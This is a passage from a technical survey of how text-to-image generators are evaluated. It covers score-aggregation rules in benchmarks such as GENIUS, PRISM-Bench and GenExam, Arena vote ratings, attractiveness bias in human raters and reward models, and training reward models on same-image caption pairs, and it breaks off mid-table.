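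A plain mean gives every score the same weight. *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) averages scores for prompt alignment and aesthetics, so a one-point gain in either offsets a one-point loss in the other. AIBench (Liao and colleagues) averages the scores for its four logic levels and one aesthetic score, which gives aesthetics a fifth of the weight.

The geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them. Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, have a model judge give several sub-scores from 0 to 10 for semantic consistency (α) and several for perceptual quality (β). They take the lowest in each group and compute

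O = √(min(α₁, α₂, …) × min(β₁, β₂, …))

Suppose a picture that must combine two objects from reference photographs gets 8 for following the prompt, 9 for the first object, 2 for the second, and 9 for both naturalness and lack of distortion. The mean of the five sub-scores is 7.4. VIEScore instead takes the square root of the lowest semantic score times the lowest perceptual score, which gives √(2 × 9), or about 4.2. *T2T-VICL* (2025), which uses VIEScore, explains that a picture should lose points if either instruction following or visual quality fails. The rule treats the two alike, so an accurate but ugly diagram with 9 for semantics and 2 for perceptual quality also gets 4.2.

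The strictest rule is an all-or-nothing pass. Each requirement r is 1 if the picture meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the total is the product

S = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the total to 0 if an image fails any requirement of a prompt that tests one specific piece of knowledge. For open-ended prompts, which allow many good pictures, it averages the scores for the requirements instead.

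*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a strict score and a relaxed score for 1,000 exam-style drawing problems. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that satisfy every scoring point and get full marks for spelling, logical consistency and readability. The relaxed score is a weighted mean, with a weight of 0.7 for the scoring points and 0.1 for each of the other three marks.

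### A worked example

The table applies three of these rules to two generators' scores on the implicit-pattern tasks of GENIUS:

| Generator | Rules | Consistency | Looks | GENIUS weights | Equal weights | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 26.74 | 27.03 | 84.30 | 29.7 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 12.05 | 0.70 | 96.39 | 12.3 | 36.4 | 9.3 |

With the GENIUS weights, for instance, Bagel gets 0.6 × 26.74 + 0.35 × 27.03 + 0.05 × 84.30 = 29.7.

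With the GENIUS weights, Seedream 4.0 totals 12.3 points. Aesthetic quality has a weight of only 5% but supplies 4.8 of those points, because the model scores so little on anything else. Equal weights nearly triple the total to 36.4, with 32.1 points coming from aesthetic quality. Bagel's total is higher under all three rules, at 2.4 times Seedream 4.0's with the GENIUS weights, 1.3 times with equal weights and 4.2 times with the geometric mean.

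The geometric means in the table are based on each generator's average scores. Ku and colleagues instead calculate a geometric mean for each picture and then average the results, which would give Seedream 4.0 a much lower score. Its consistency ratings average 0.70%, so at most 1.4% of them can be above 0. Every picture with a consistency rating of 0 would get a total of 0, so the generator's average would be about 1 at most.

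### Inflated levels

The clearest case of an inflated total is BLIP3o-NEXT on AIBench. It averages 1.5 on the four logic levels and scores 47.21 for aesthetics, which contributes 9.44 of its 10.66 total points. Its rank is still right, because it comes last with or without the aesthetic score.

PRISM-Bench has a similar case among its prompts that ask for text in the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open generator, scores 8.0 for alignment and 33.1 for aesthetics. Its total is 20.6, more than twice its alignment score.

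Appearance also inflates a total more when it is scored leniently. On the implicit-pattern tasks of GENIUS, where the judge is lenient about appearance, equal weights would raise the average total from 38 to 51. These averages exclude Qwen-Image because its scores are doubtful.

WISE instructs its judge to be extremely strict on all three scores and to give a 2 for aesthetics only to pictures comparable to a masterpiece. When Niu and colleagues doubled the combined weight of realism and aesthetics from 30% to 60%, Qwen-Image's total rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, and the total of Janus-1.3B, the weakest generator, fell from 0.20 to 0.18.

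### Distorted rankings

On PRISM-Bench, the aesthetic score decides first place. Fang and colleagues used two model judges, and both gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image the higher score for alignment and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 the higher score for aesthetics:

| Judge | Generator | Alignment | Aesthetics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.1 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-Image-1 | 86.9 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
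| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 85.0 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-Image-1 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

GPT-Image-1 has the higher average with either judge's scores. With the second judge's scores, Gemini would come out ahead if alignment counted for more than about 56% of the total. With GPT-4.1's scores, alignment would have to count for about 92%, because GPT-4.1 rates the two generators almost equally on alignment.

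Lower in the ranking, GPT-4.1 gives Janus-Pro a higher alignment score than Playground (64.2 versus 62.6), but Playground's average is 3.4 points higher because of its aesthetic score. This reversal depends on the judge, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores Janus-Pro higher on both alignment and aesthetics.

Changing the weights often affects generators' ranking less than their scores. On the implicit-pattern tasks of GENIUS, replacing the official weights with equal ones raises the average total of 11 generators by 13 points, but only one pair changes places. OmniGen2, which follows the rules slightly better than Bagel, leads it by 30.5 to 29.7 with the official weights, while equal weights put Bagel, which makes better-looking pictures, ahead by 46.0 to 43.9.

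A component can affect the ranking only if generators differ on it. If every generator scored 92 for looks, looks would add the same number of points to each total, whatever the weight. One way to measure a component's influence is its share of the variation in the totals:

share = w × σ × ρ / σₛ

Here w is the component's weight, σ is the standard deviation of the generators' scores on it, ρ is its correlation with the total, and σₛ is the standard deviation of the totals. For a weighted mean, the shares of all components add up to 1.

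In AIBench, aesthetics has a weight of 20% but accounts for only about 6% of the spread in combined scores, because the 14 generators differ much more in logic. Their mean logic scores run from 1.5 to 83.5, while their aesthetic scores run from 32.7 to 57.5. Aesthetics can still change the order of generators with similar logic scores. Z-Image has a mean logic score of 42.9, against 39.4 for Qwen-Image-2512, but Qwen-Image-2512 scores 20 points higher for aesthetics and has the higher combined score, 42.8 against 41.6.

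In PRISM-Bench, alignment and aesthetics scores vary by about the same amount, so aesthetics has roughly the influence that its weight of one half suggests. This is unusual among composite indicators, where *Ratings and rankings* (2011) finds that a component's weight hardly ever matches its influence. In most of the cases it examines, no set of weights could achieve the intended influence because of the correlations between components.

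Correlation also explains why a ranking can stay almost the same when the weights change a lot. If the generators with the best-looking pictures also follow prompts best, every set of weights produces the same order. When Niu and colleagues doubled the weight of realism and aesthetics, the new ranking of 13 generators had a correlation of 0.993 with the original. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for pictures of abstract concepts, likewise ranks six generators in the same order with equal weights as with weights based on human judgments. However, its weights apply to different parts of the meaning, so this result is little evidence of what happens when weight shifts from meaning to looks.

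### Average compliance can also flatter

A combined score can overstate how well a generator performs even if it leaves out appearance. Suppose a diagram has ten requirements, and a generator meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average compliance is 90%, but the chance that a diagram meets all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one reversed arrow makes a diagram unusable, the 35% figure matters more to someone who needs a diagram.

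GenExam shows the same effect in real pictures:

| Generator | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1 | 62.2 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 12.3 | 59.5 |
| FLUX.2 max | 8.6 | 61.6 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2.4 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1.5 | 35.3 |

GPT-Image-1 gets more than 60% of the marks, but only about one in eight of its pictures is fully correct. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Seedream 4.5 ranks above FLUX.2 max on the strict score but below it on the relaxed one.

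The strict scores are still higher than they would be if errors were independent. GenExam has an average of 6.9 scoring points per picture, plus three checks on spelling, logic and readability, so a typical picture must meet about ten requirements. If each requirement were met independently, with a probability equal to the relaxed score, the strict scores would be about 48% for Nano Banana Pro, 13% for GPT-Image-1.5 and 1% for GPT-Image-1. The comparison is rough because the requirements carry different weights, but it suggests that errors cluster, with several in some pictures and none in others.

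The order in which scores are averaged also affects the result. GenEval2, a test of prompt adherence, reports separate averages for five skills. *EvoGen-Harness* (2026) reports that Nano Banana scores 0.97 for objects, 0.90 for attributes, 0.68 for counts, 0.70 for positions and 0.45 for verbs. The arithmetic mean of these averages is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.72, but the model's overall score is 0.45. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) explains that GenEval2 takes the geometric mean of all the answers for each prompt before averaging across prompts, so a single failure lowers the score for the whole picture.

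Averaging across subjects can also hide a weakness. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) notes that cultural prompts make up 40% of the overall WISE score and chemistry only 10%. Qwen-Image's overall score of 0.62 therefore gives little sign of its 0.40 in chemistry.

All-or-nothing scores have drawbacks of their own. GenExam's strict score cannot separate ten of the systems, which all score 0.0 even though their relaxed scores range from 6.7 to 21.2. One mistake by the judge can also change the result for a whole picture. In Yu and colleagues' test, the judge agreed with people on 94.5% of individual questions but on only 88.1% of complete pictures.

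*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a compromise for scoring alignment with a prompt. It uses a weighted mean but limits the total when one part fails badly, to keep averaging "from hiding severe failures." When a part scores 0.3 or lower, the total is limited to 0.35 for subjects and counts, 0.50 for text, 0.55 for attributes, and 0.65 for either layout and relations or actions and poses. For example, a diagram without text that is perfect except for a score of 0.2 on layout and relations would have a weighted mean of 0.88, which the limit reduces to 0.65.

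### Which totals are most likely to mislead

Good looks do little to hide logical errors in the official GENIUS total, because appearance can add at most 5 points out of 100. An and colleagues claim that good looks mask such errors, but if they do, it is not through this total. Nano Banana Pro's total of 57.19 is lower than its mean rule score of 60.7 across the five types of task, mainly because of its consistency scores. WISE gives aesthetics a weight of 10%, and GenExam's relaxed score doesn't reward beauty.

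This criticism applies more to equally weighted averages, such as the one in PRISM-Bench. But Fang and colleagues publish both of the scores they average, so a reader who cares mostly about alignment can weight them differently. Readers can't do this with a single preference score, such as an Arena rating based on people's votes, because it doesn't show how much weight voters gave to looks.

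## Human votes and expert checks

Companies treat people's votes between images as an important measure of progress, although the votes don't show how much the images' appearance influenced voters. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) introduces a new generator by citing its rank on the public website Arena and its gain of 79 rating points over the previous version.

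### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, receives two images, each from an unnamed generator, and votes for one. The site then reveals the generators' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are known do not count, so a company's reputation should not affect its rating.

Arena calculates the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It gives each generator a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale familiar from chess, this chance is

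P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The calculation finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. With two generators, A and B, if A wins 60 votes out of 100, its rating is 70 points higher than B's. With more generators, votes between A and C and between C and B also provide indirect evidence of how A compares with B.

Generators with different ranks can be almost equally popular. On November 29, 2026, Arena listed GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first for art prompts with 1,422 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst second with 1,418. By the formula, the leader would win 50.6% of votes against the runner-up and 72% against Seedream 5.0 Pro, which had 1,258 points.

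### What voters are asked to judge

Arena lets visitors choose their own criteria for voting. In *How It Works*, Arena tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs" and vote for the one they prefer. In January 2026, Arena described its image leaderboard as a comparison of how well generators match text descriptions. By November, Arena asked only which model was best for image generation.

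The mix of prompts also affects what the votes measure. After analyzing more than 4 million prompts, Arena introduced seven categories: commercial design, 3D modeling, cartoons and fantasy, photorealistic images, art, portraits, and text rendering. Photorealistic and cinematic images are the most common, at about 43% of prompts. No category covers scientific diagrams or charts, so a generator may lose few votes for often reversing arrows. Rankings also differ between categories. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits.

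Artificial Analysis, which runs a rival leaderboard, does more to make voters look carefully. Its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes screened evaluators who see short hints about what each prompt tests and must spend a minimum time with each image before voting. The company samples prompts evenly across ten kinds of use, one of which includes diagrams, infographics and charts. These measures should help evaluators notice an error such as a reversed arrow, but they don't determine how much it should count. In 2024, the company asked people which image best reflected the prompt, but it now asks which one they prefer.

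### Missing an error and not minding it

Suppose a voter chooses an attractive diagram with a reversed arrow over a plain, correct one. The voter may have missed the error, or may have seen it and preferred the attractive diagram anyway. This is masking only if the diagram's appearance caused the voter to miss the error.

A voter may also lack the knowledge to recognize an error. Anyone can check whether the percentages in a pie chart add up to 100, but someone who doesn't know that PTEN inhibits PIP3 will overlook a wrong arrow between them, whether the figure is polished or plain. An expert check can remove this problem, but researchers would still have to compare plain and polished versions of the same image to show that polish masks errors.

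Without such a comparison, a leaderboard that favors good looks is not evidence of masking. It can rank the less accurate generator first even if voters notice every error and always put accuracy first. Suppose generator A draws the arrow correctly 80% of the time and generator B only 40%, but B's diagrams look better. Voters choose the correct diagram if only one is correct, and the better-looking one otherwise:

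| Outcome | How often | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is correct | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | A |
| Only B is correct | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | B |
| Both are correct, or neither is | 44% | B |

B wins 52% of the votes and gets a rating 14 points higher than A's, although A is correct twice as often. If voters sometimes decided on looks even when only one diagram was correct, B's lead would grow, whether or not they had seen the error.

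### Do the generators that win votes follow prompts best?

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Arena, compared Arena's ratings with a checklist test of prompt adherence. From the prompts that visitors submitted between January and March 2026, they chose 310 very long ones with many separate requirements, averaging about 430 words. One prompt asks for a full-body portrait of a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo on her right collarbone and a silver cross earring in her left ear, among many other details.

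Gemini 3 Pro converted each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, some of which depend on others. If a requested earring is missing, for instance, the image fails any question about the earring's color or position, so it can't earn credit for the color of some other object. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions, and the score is the percentage of "yes" answers. In a separate check on 1,810 questions about 100 images, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator 93% of the time.

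The table shows the results for 11 generators. The ranks by votes include only these 11:

| Generator | Checklist score | Rank by checklist | Arena rating | Rank by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 85.5 | 1 | 1,244 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 84.9 | 2 | 1,170 | 3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 79.6 | 3 | 1,242 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 78.7 | 4 | 1,109 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 76.8 | 5 (tied) | 1,132 | 7 |
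| Nano Banana | 76.8 | 5 (tied) | 1,152 | 4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 72.2 | 7 | 1,115 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 68.0 | 8 | 1,148 | 6 |
| Imagen 4 | 65.9 | 9 | 1,130 | 8 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 60.9 | 10 | 1,151 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 52.3 | 11 | 1,049 | 11 |

The Arena and faithfulness rankings have a correlation of about +0.65, with the same three generators at the top and the same one at the bottom, so Ban and colleagues' conclusion that high Arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness" is too strong. Without Recraft V4, the correlation rises to +0.79. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, since Nano Banana, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Imagen 4 Ultra have Arena ratings within four points of each other.

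The two measures conflict most strikingly for Recraft V4 and HunyuanImage 3.0. Recraft V4 meets 18 percentage points more of the requirements, but the Arena ratings imply that voters would choose HunyuanImage 3.0 about 56% of the time. Ban and colleagues take results like this as a sign that people sometimes put aesthetics ahead of prompt adherence. They may be right, but they did not score the aesthetic quality of these generators' images, so another difference between the generators could explain the votes.

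The votes also come mostly from easier prompts. A random sample of about 10,000 Arena prompts averaged 602 characters, or roughly 100 words. Ban and colleagues also tested the generators on two older benchmarks with simpler prompts. On DPG-Bench, whose prompts average about 70 words, Recraft V4 scored 95.6 and HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 94.7. On DSG, they scored 91.4 and 83.7. If two generators follow ordinary prompts about equally well, as the DPG-Bench scores suggest, even a careful voter will often have to choose the image that looks better.

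Voters probably miss errors on the hardest prompts, but the length of those prompts may be enough to explain this. Nano Banana Pro failed 10 to 17 of the 67 to 74 requirements in each of two example prompts. Few people would check that many details before voting, even if neither image was attractive.

A more direct test would apply the checklist to the same images that people voted on and count how often the image with fewer errors lost. This would measure how much errors matter to voters, but it wouldn't show whether voters noticed them. Whether they noticed matters less to a developer who trains a generator on votes, because an error that doesn't change the vote provides no training signal. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which used about 5 million Arena votes, describes preference data as "largely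 blind" to requirements such as including every requested object.

### Attractive faces and judgments of image quality

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used faces to test whether people judge an image's technical quality separately from how appealing its subject is. They recruited 51 people online and analyzed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in every set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference." Participants then rated the attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity of each face from 0 to 100.

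The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set. These should have similar technical quality, so attractiveness should not affect their order if people rank by quality alone. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences over all sets.

Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher under both instructions, with p-values of 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). These p-values indicate that the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the effects are. The task order is also a weakness, because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and putting a face first may have led some of them to rate it as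 more attractive.

To estimate the possible effect on a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues treated real and AI-generated faces as two competing generators. Both started with 1,500 points. The simulation then went through the participants' choices in random order, and updated each side's rating R after every comparison:

new R = R + 64 × (S − P)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and P is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings. The simulation ran 10,000 times for each of two selections of faces. In one, the AI faces were much more attractive, with an average rating of 68 against 34 for the real ones. In the other, the real faces were somewhat more attractive, with an average of 64 against 54 for the AI faces.

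| Instruction | Lead of AI faces when more attractive | Lead of real faces when more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both combined | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons and is larger than the 92-point gap between Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro in the Arena ratings above. But Mannering and colleagues chose the faces to differ greatly in attractiveness, and they present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not a measured one. On Arena, both generators receive the same prompt and many images contain no face, so the effect on actual ratings is probably much smaller.

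Asking about fidelity only slightly reduced the lead of the attractive AI faces, from 131 points to 117. People asked to judge technical quality still usually chose an attractive generated face over a less attractive photograph. This could be masking if the generated faces had visible defects that participants overlooked, but the researchers did not ask participants to find defects, and some generated faces may not have had any.

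Mannering and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which Makowski and colleagues showed people real faces and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. People were more likely to judge attractive faces to be real. Attractiveness therefore seems to affect what people believe about an image, as well as which image they prefer. But since every face was real, the experiment can't show whether attractiveness makes people miss signs that an image is fake. Participants also saw each face only briefly, whereas arena voters can look for as long as they want.

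### The same preference in reward models

Reward models that learn from human votes can pick up the same preference. Mannering and colleagues took 100 images of faces and used another model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as attractiveness, age and hair color, one at a time. This gave them 16,000 images. They then measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of each edit.

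| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for either of two comparison models that had not learned from preference votes, which suggests that the bias comes from the votes. Editing an image for attractiveness might also change other things, such as image quality, so Mannering and colleagues repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five models whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with human judgments of attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two datasets.

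The instructions to annotators may explain why ImageReward differs from the other reward models. PickScore's annotators had to click the image they personally preferred, and annotators for the HPS models had to consider aesthetic appeal along with other qualities. ImageReward's annotators ranked images by how well they matched the prompt and by their fidelity and harmlessness. But they also wrote descriptions and gave numerical ratings before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. In the experiment with faces, people who took longer showed less bias, though the difference was not statistically significant. Because the annotation procedures also differed, comparing the reward models can't isolate the effect of the instructions' wording.

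HPSv2.1 is supposed to take the prompt into account, but it can give higher scores to attractive faces even when the prompt asks for unattractive ones. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to increase the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model estimated the attractiveness of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. For PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. This is masking by a reward model, in the sense that good looks outweighed a clear failure to follow the prompt. It doesn't show that people would make the same mistake, because the participants ranked faces without a prompt to compare them with.

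### Raters who score and mark errors

Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, tested 14 generators on up to 3,600 tasks. Some tasks ask for a new image and others for a change to an existing one, and they cover six topics, from artworks to screenshots. Three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on four criteria, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- Prompt relevance is whether the image reflects the instruction.
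- Aesthetic quality covers visual appeal and design, including crowded layouts and inconsistent fonts.
- Content coherence is whether the image makes sense. A label that points to the wrong part would lower this score, as would a chart titled "growth" in which the values fall.
- Artifacts are visible defects such as garbled text or extra limbs, with higher scores for fewer defects.

If generators produced beautiful but illogical infographics, one would expect high scores for aesthetics and low ones for coherence. The averages do not show this:

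| Topic | Aesthetic quality | Content coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic images | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Artworks | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Information graphics | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Screenshots | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Both scores are much lower for infographics and screenshots than for photorealistic images, probably in part because garbled text and poor layouts make an image both ugly and confusing. But raters may also let a general impression affect every score. If so, an attractive chart with a mismatched legend could get too high a score for coherence, and the averages would hide the difference between its appearance and its coherence. Human scores alone can't rule this out, so one would need to compare them with a list of the errors in each image.

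There is a clearer gap between aesthetics and prompt relevance, especially when generators edit images:

| Generator | New image: relevance | New image: aesthetics | Edit: relevance | Edit: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| BAGEL | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

These figures are for tasks with only a text instruction and, for edits, the image to be changed. OmniGen2's gap grows from 10 points to 25. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues observed two kinds of failure that help to explain why editing produces such gaps. Generators sometimes return the original image unchanged, and sometimes draw a completely new one, which OmniGen2 did in about 17% of cases. An unchanged photograph can look good and make sense even though the generator ignored the instruction. The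 low relevance scores show that raters noticed many of these failures.

When the task is to create a new image from text, the generators that make the best-looking images also tend to follow the prompt best. Across ten generators, the rank correlation between people's scores for the two qualities is about +0.91. Most of the benchmarks with automated judges show the same pattern.

### How far people and a model judge agree

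Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the images. They compared each annotator with the average of the other two, and compared the model with the same averages. The last column shows how much higher or lower the model's scores were than people's:

| Criterion | Correlation between people | Correlation of model with people | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
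| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

Annotators agreed least about content coherence, even less than about aesthetic quality. Some may have noticed logical errors that others missed, or they may have seen the same errors and disagreed about how serious they were. They may also have given most images such similar scores that small differences changed the order.

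Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another on everything except artifacts. It was stricter than people on relevance and coherence and more lenient on visible defects such as unreadable text. If attractive images had misled the model more than they misled people, it would probably have been more lenient than people on coherence. But a comparison with human scores can't reveal errors that both people and the model overlooked.

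The annotators' marks could help separate errors that people miss from errors they tolerate. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the objects that should appear, and the annotators marked those that were missing, wrong or distorted. A program also divided each image into regions, and the annotators selected the ones with visible flaws or inconsistencies. An annotator who marks a wrong label but still gives the image a high score has seen the error and tolerated it. If two annotators mark the label and the third does not, the third may have missed it.

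The instructions asked annotators to mark what had lowered their scores, so someone who saw an error and didn't mind it might leave it unmarked. Researchers could address this by asking annotators to mark every error they see, whether or not it matters to them.

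## Tests of automated judges and reward models

People can vote on only a small share of the images that developers need to score, so reward models and model judges score most of the rest. Researchers can run more controlled tests on these programs than on voters, because a program can score thousands of cases that differ in a single detail.

### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model takes an image x and a prompt c and outputs a number, r(x, c). It learns from preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, the image that a person preferred (x₁) and the one that the person rejected (x₂). Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does, but with the rewards of two images in place of the ratings of two generators:

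P(x₁ beats x₂) = σ(r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Two images with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by reducing the average of −log σ(d) over all pairs.

The formula doesn't include the reason for the choice. If a polished diagram with a correct arrow beats a rough one with a reversed arrow, the reward model can fit the vote by rewarding the polish, the correct arrow or both. Polish is usually easier to detect. The strength of the training signal from a pair is 1 − σ(d), which falls from 0.5 when the rewards are equal to 0.05 when the winner leads by three points. Once polish alone produces a lead that large, the model learns little about arrows from that pair.

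Pairs in which the better-looking image is wrong could correct this, but only if annotators vote for the plainer one, and they may have been instructed not to. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), annotators for HPDv2, the dataset behind the reward model HPSv2, ranked images by quality and by match with the prompt, and quality took precedence. The annotators for Qwen-Image-2.0 had the opposite priority. A reward model that puts looks ahead of correctness may therefore reflect its annotators' instructions rather than a learned shortcut.

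### One image, two captions

In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a reward model's understanding by giving it one image and two captions, only one of which is right, and checking which caption gets the higher reward. Because both captions are paired with the same image, its beauty can't favor either one.

They built eight such tests from existing benchmarks. Winoground uses captions that arrange the same things differently, WhatsUp tests positions such as "above" and "in the top-left," and CV-Count tests counting. The others cover added, replaced or swapped details, spatial relations and more counting. Su and colleagues also measured how often each model agreed with people's choices in ImageRewardDB, a set of ordinary preference pairs. Guessing would give 50% on everything in the table:

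| Model | Preference accuracy | Understanding, mean of eight tests | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

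PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 perform close to chance when judging the positions of objects. Preference training is probably not the main reason, because CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, does no better without it. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP, so they had little ability to judge positions before preference training.

According to Su and colleagues, HPSv3's developers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on more than a million preference pairs. Preference accuracy rose from 56.6% to 66.8%, while understanding fell from 89.4% to 76.5%. However, Fu and colleagues list the older Qwen2-VL as HPSv3's base model. If they are right, part of the 13-point drop in understanding may come from comparing models built on different generations of Qwen.

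In a controlled experiment, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B on about 120,000 preference pairs from ImageRewardDB, and its score for telling a right caption from a wrong one fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. SmolVLM2, a model with a different design, fell from 76.1% to 69.4% after the same training. Preference training alone therefore made both models worse at this task.

Su and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the loss while still training only on preferences. Changing fewer of the model's parameters helped slightly but lowered preference accuracy. Averaging the parameters of the original and trained models did not help. The third method changed how the model produces its score. Reward models of this type usually add an output layer that converts the network's internal state into a number. Su and colleagues instead used the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image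 is a good image of the caption, and trained the model on that score. This kept most of the understanding, but preference accuracy was 2 percentage points lower than with the added layer.

This suggests that some of the lost understanding may still be in the network. The new output layer starts with random values, and preference pairs may not teach it to use what the network represents about counts and positions. In line with this, understanding was worse early in training than later. For a developer who uses the rewards, they are equally wrong whether the understanding is gone or just unused.

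### Why same-image pairs cancel out looks

Su and colleagues then used the same idea for training. Their argument splits the reward into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the average reward of the image over all captions. It captures whatever raises or lowers the reward regardless of the caption, including general attractiveness. The remainder, m(x, c), depends on how the image and the caption go together. For an ordinary preference pair, the difference in reward is

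[a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)]

Training can increase this difference through either bracket, so the model can learn from looks alone. A same-image pair has one image x, a correct caption c₁ and an incorrect caption c₂. The difference is now

[a(x) + m(x, c₁)] − [a(x) + m(x, c₂)] = m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)

The appearance term cancels, and the model can only improve by judging the captions better.

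For example, suppose a polished diagram with a reversed arrow has a = 4 and m = −1, and a plain, correct one has a = 1 and m = 1. Their rewards are 3 and 2, so the wrong diagram scores higher. If the model instead scores the polished diagram against two captions, one for each direction of the arrow, both scores include the same 4 points for polish, so polish can't affect which caption scores higher.

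Same-image pairs allow a different shortcut, which Su and colleagues' formula does not show. A model could learn that some captions are more likely to be true whatever the image contains. For example, "a black mug with red liquid" is less common than "a red mug with black liquid." This effect cancels out in ordinary preference pairs, where both images share one prompt, but not in same-image pairs. Tests in the same format as the training data could therefore overstate the improvement.

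### Results of adding the pairs

Su and colleagues made 37,444 same-image pairs from existing datasets, without new images or human annotation. They created the wrong captions by swapping the attributes of two objects, reversing a relation such as "left of," or changing a count by one. These pairs made up 24% of the final training data, and the rest were ordinary preference pairs.

| Base model | Training | Preference accuracy | Understanding |
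|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B | None | 55.3 | 85.4 |
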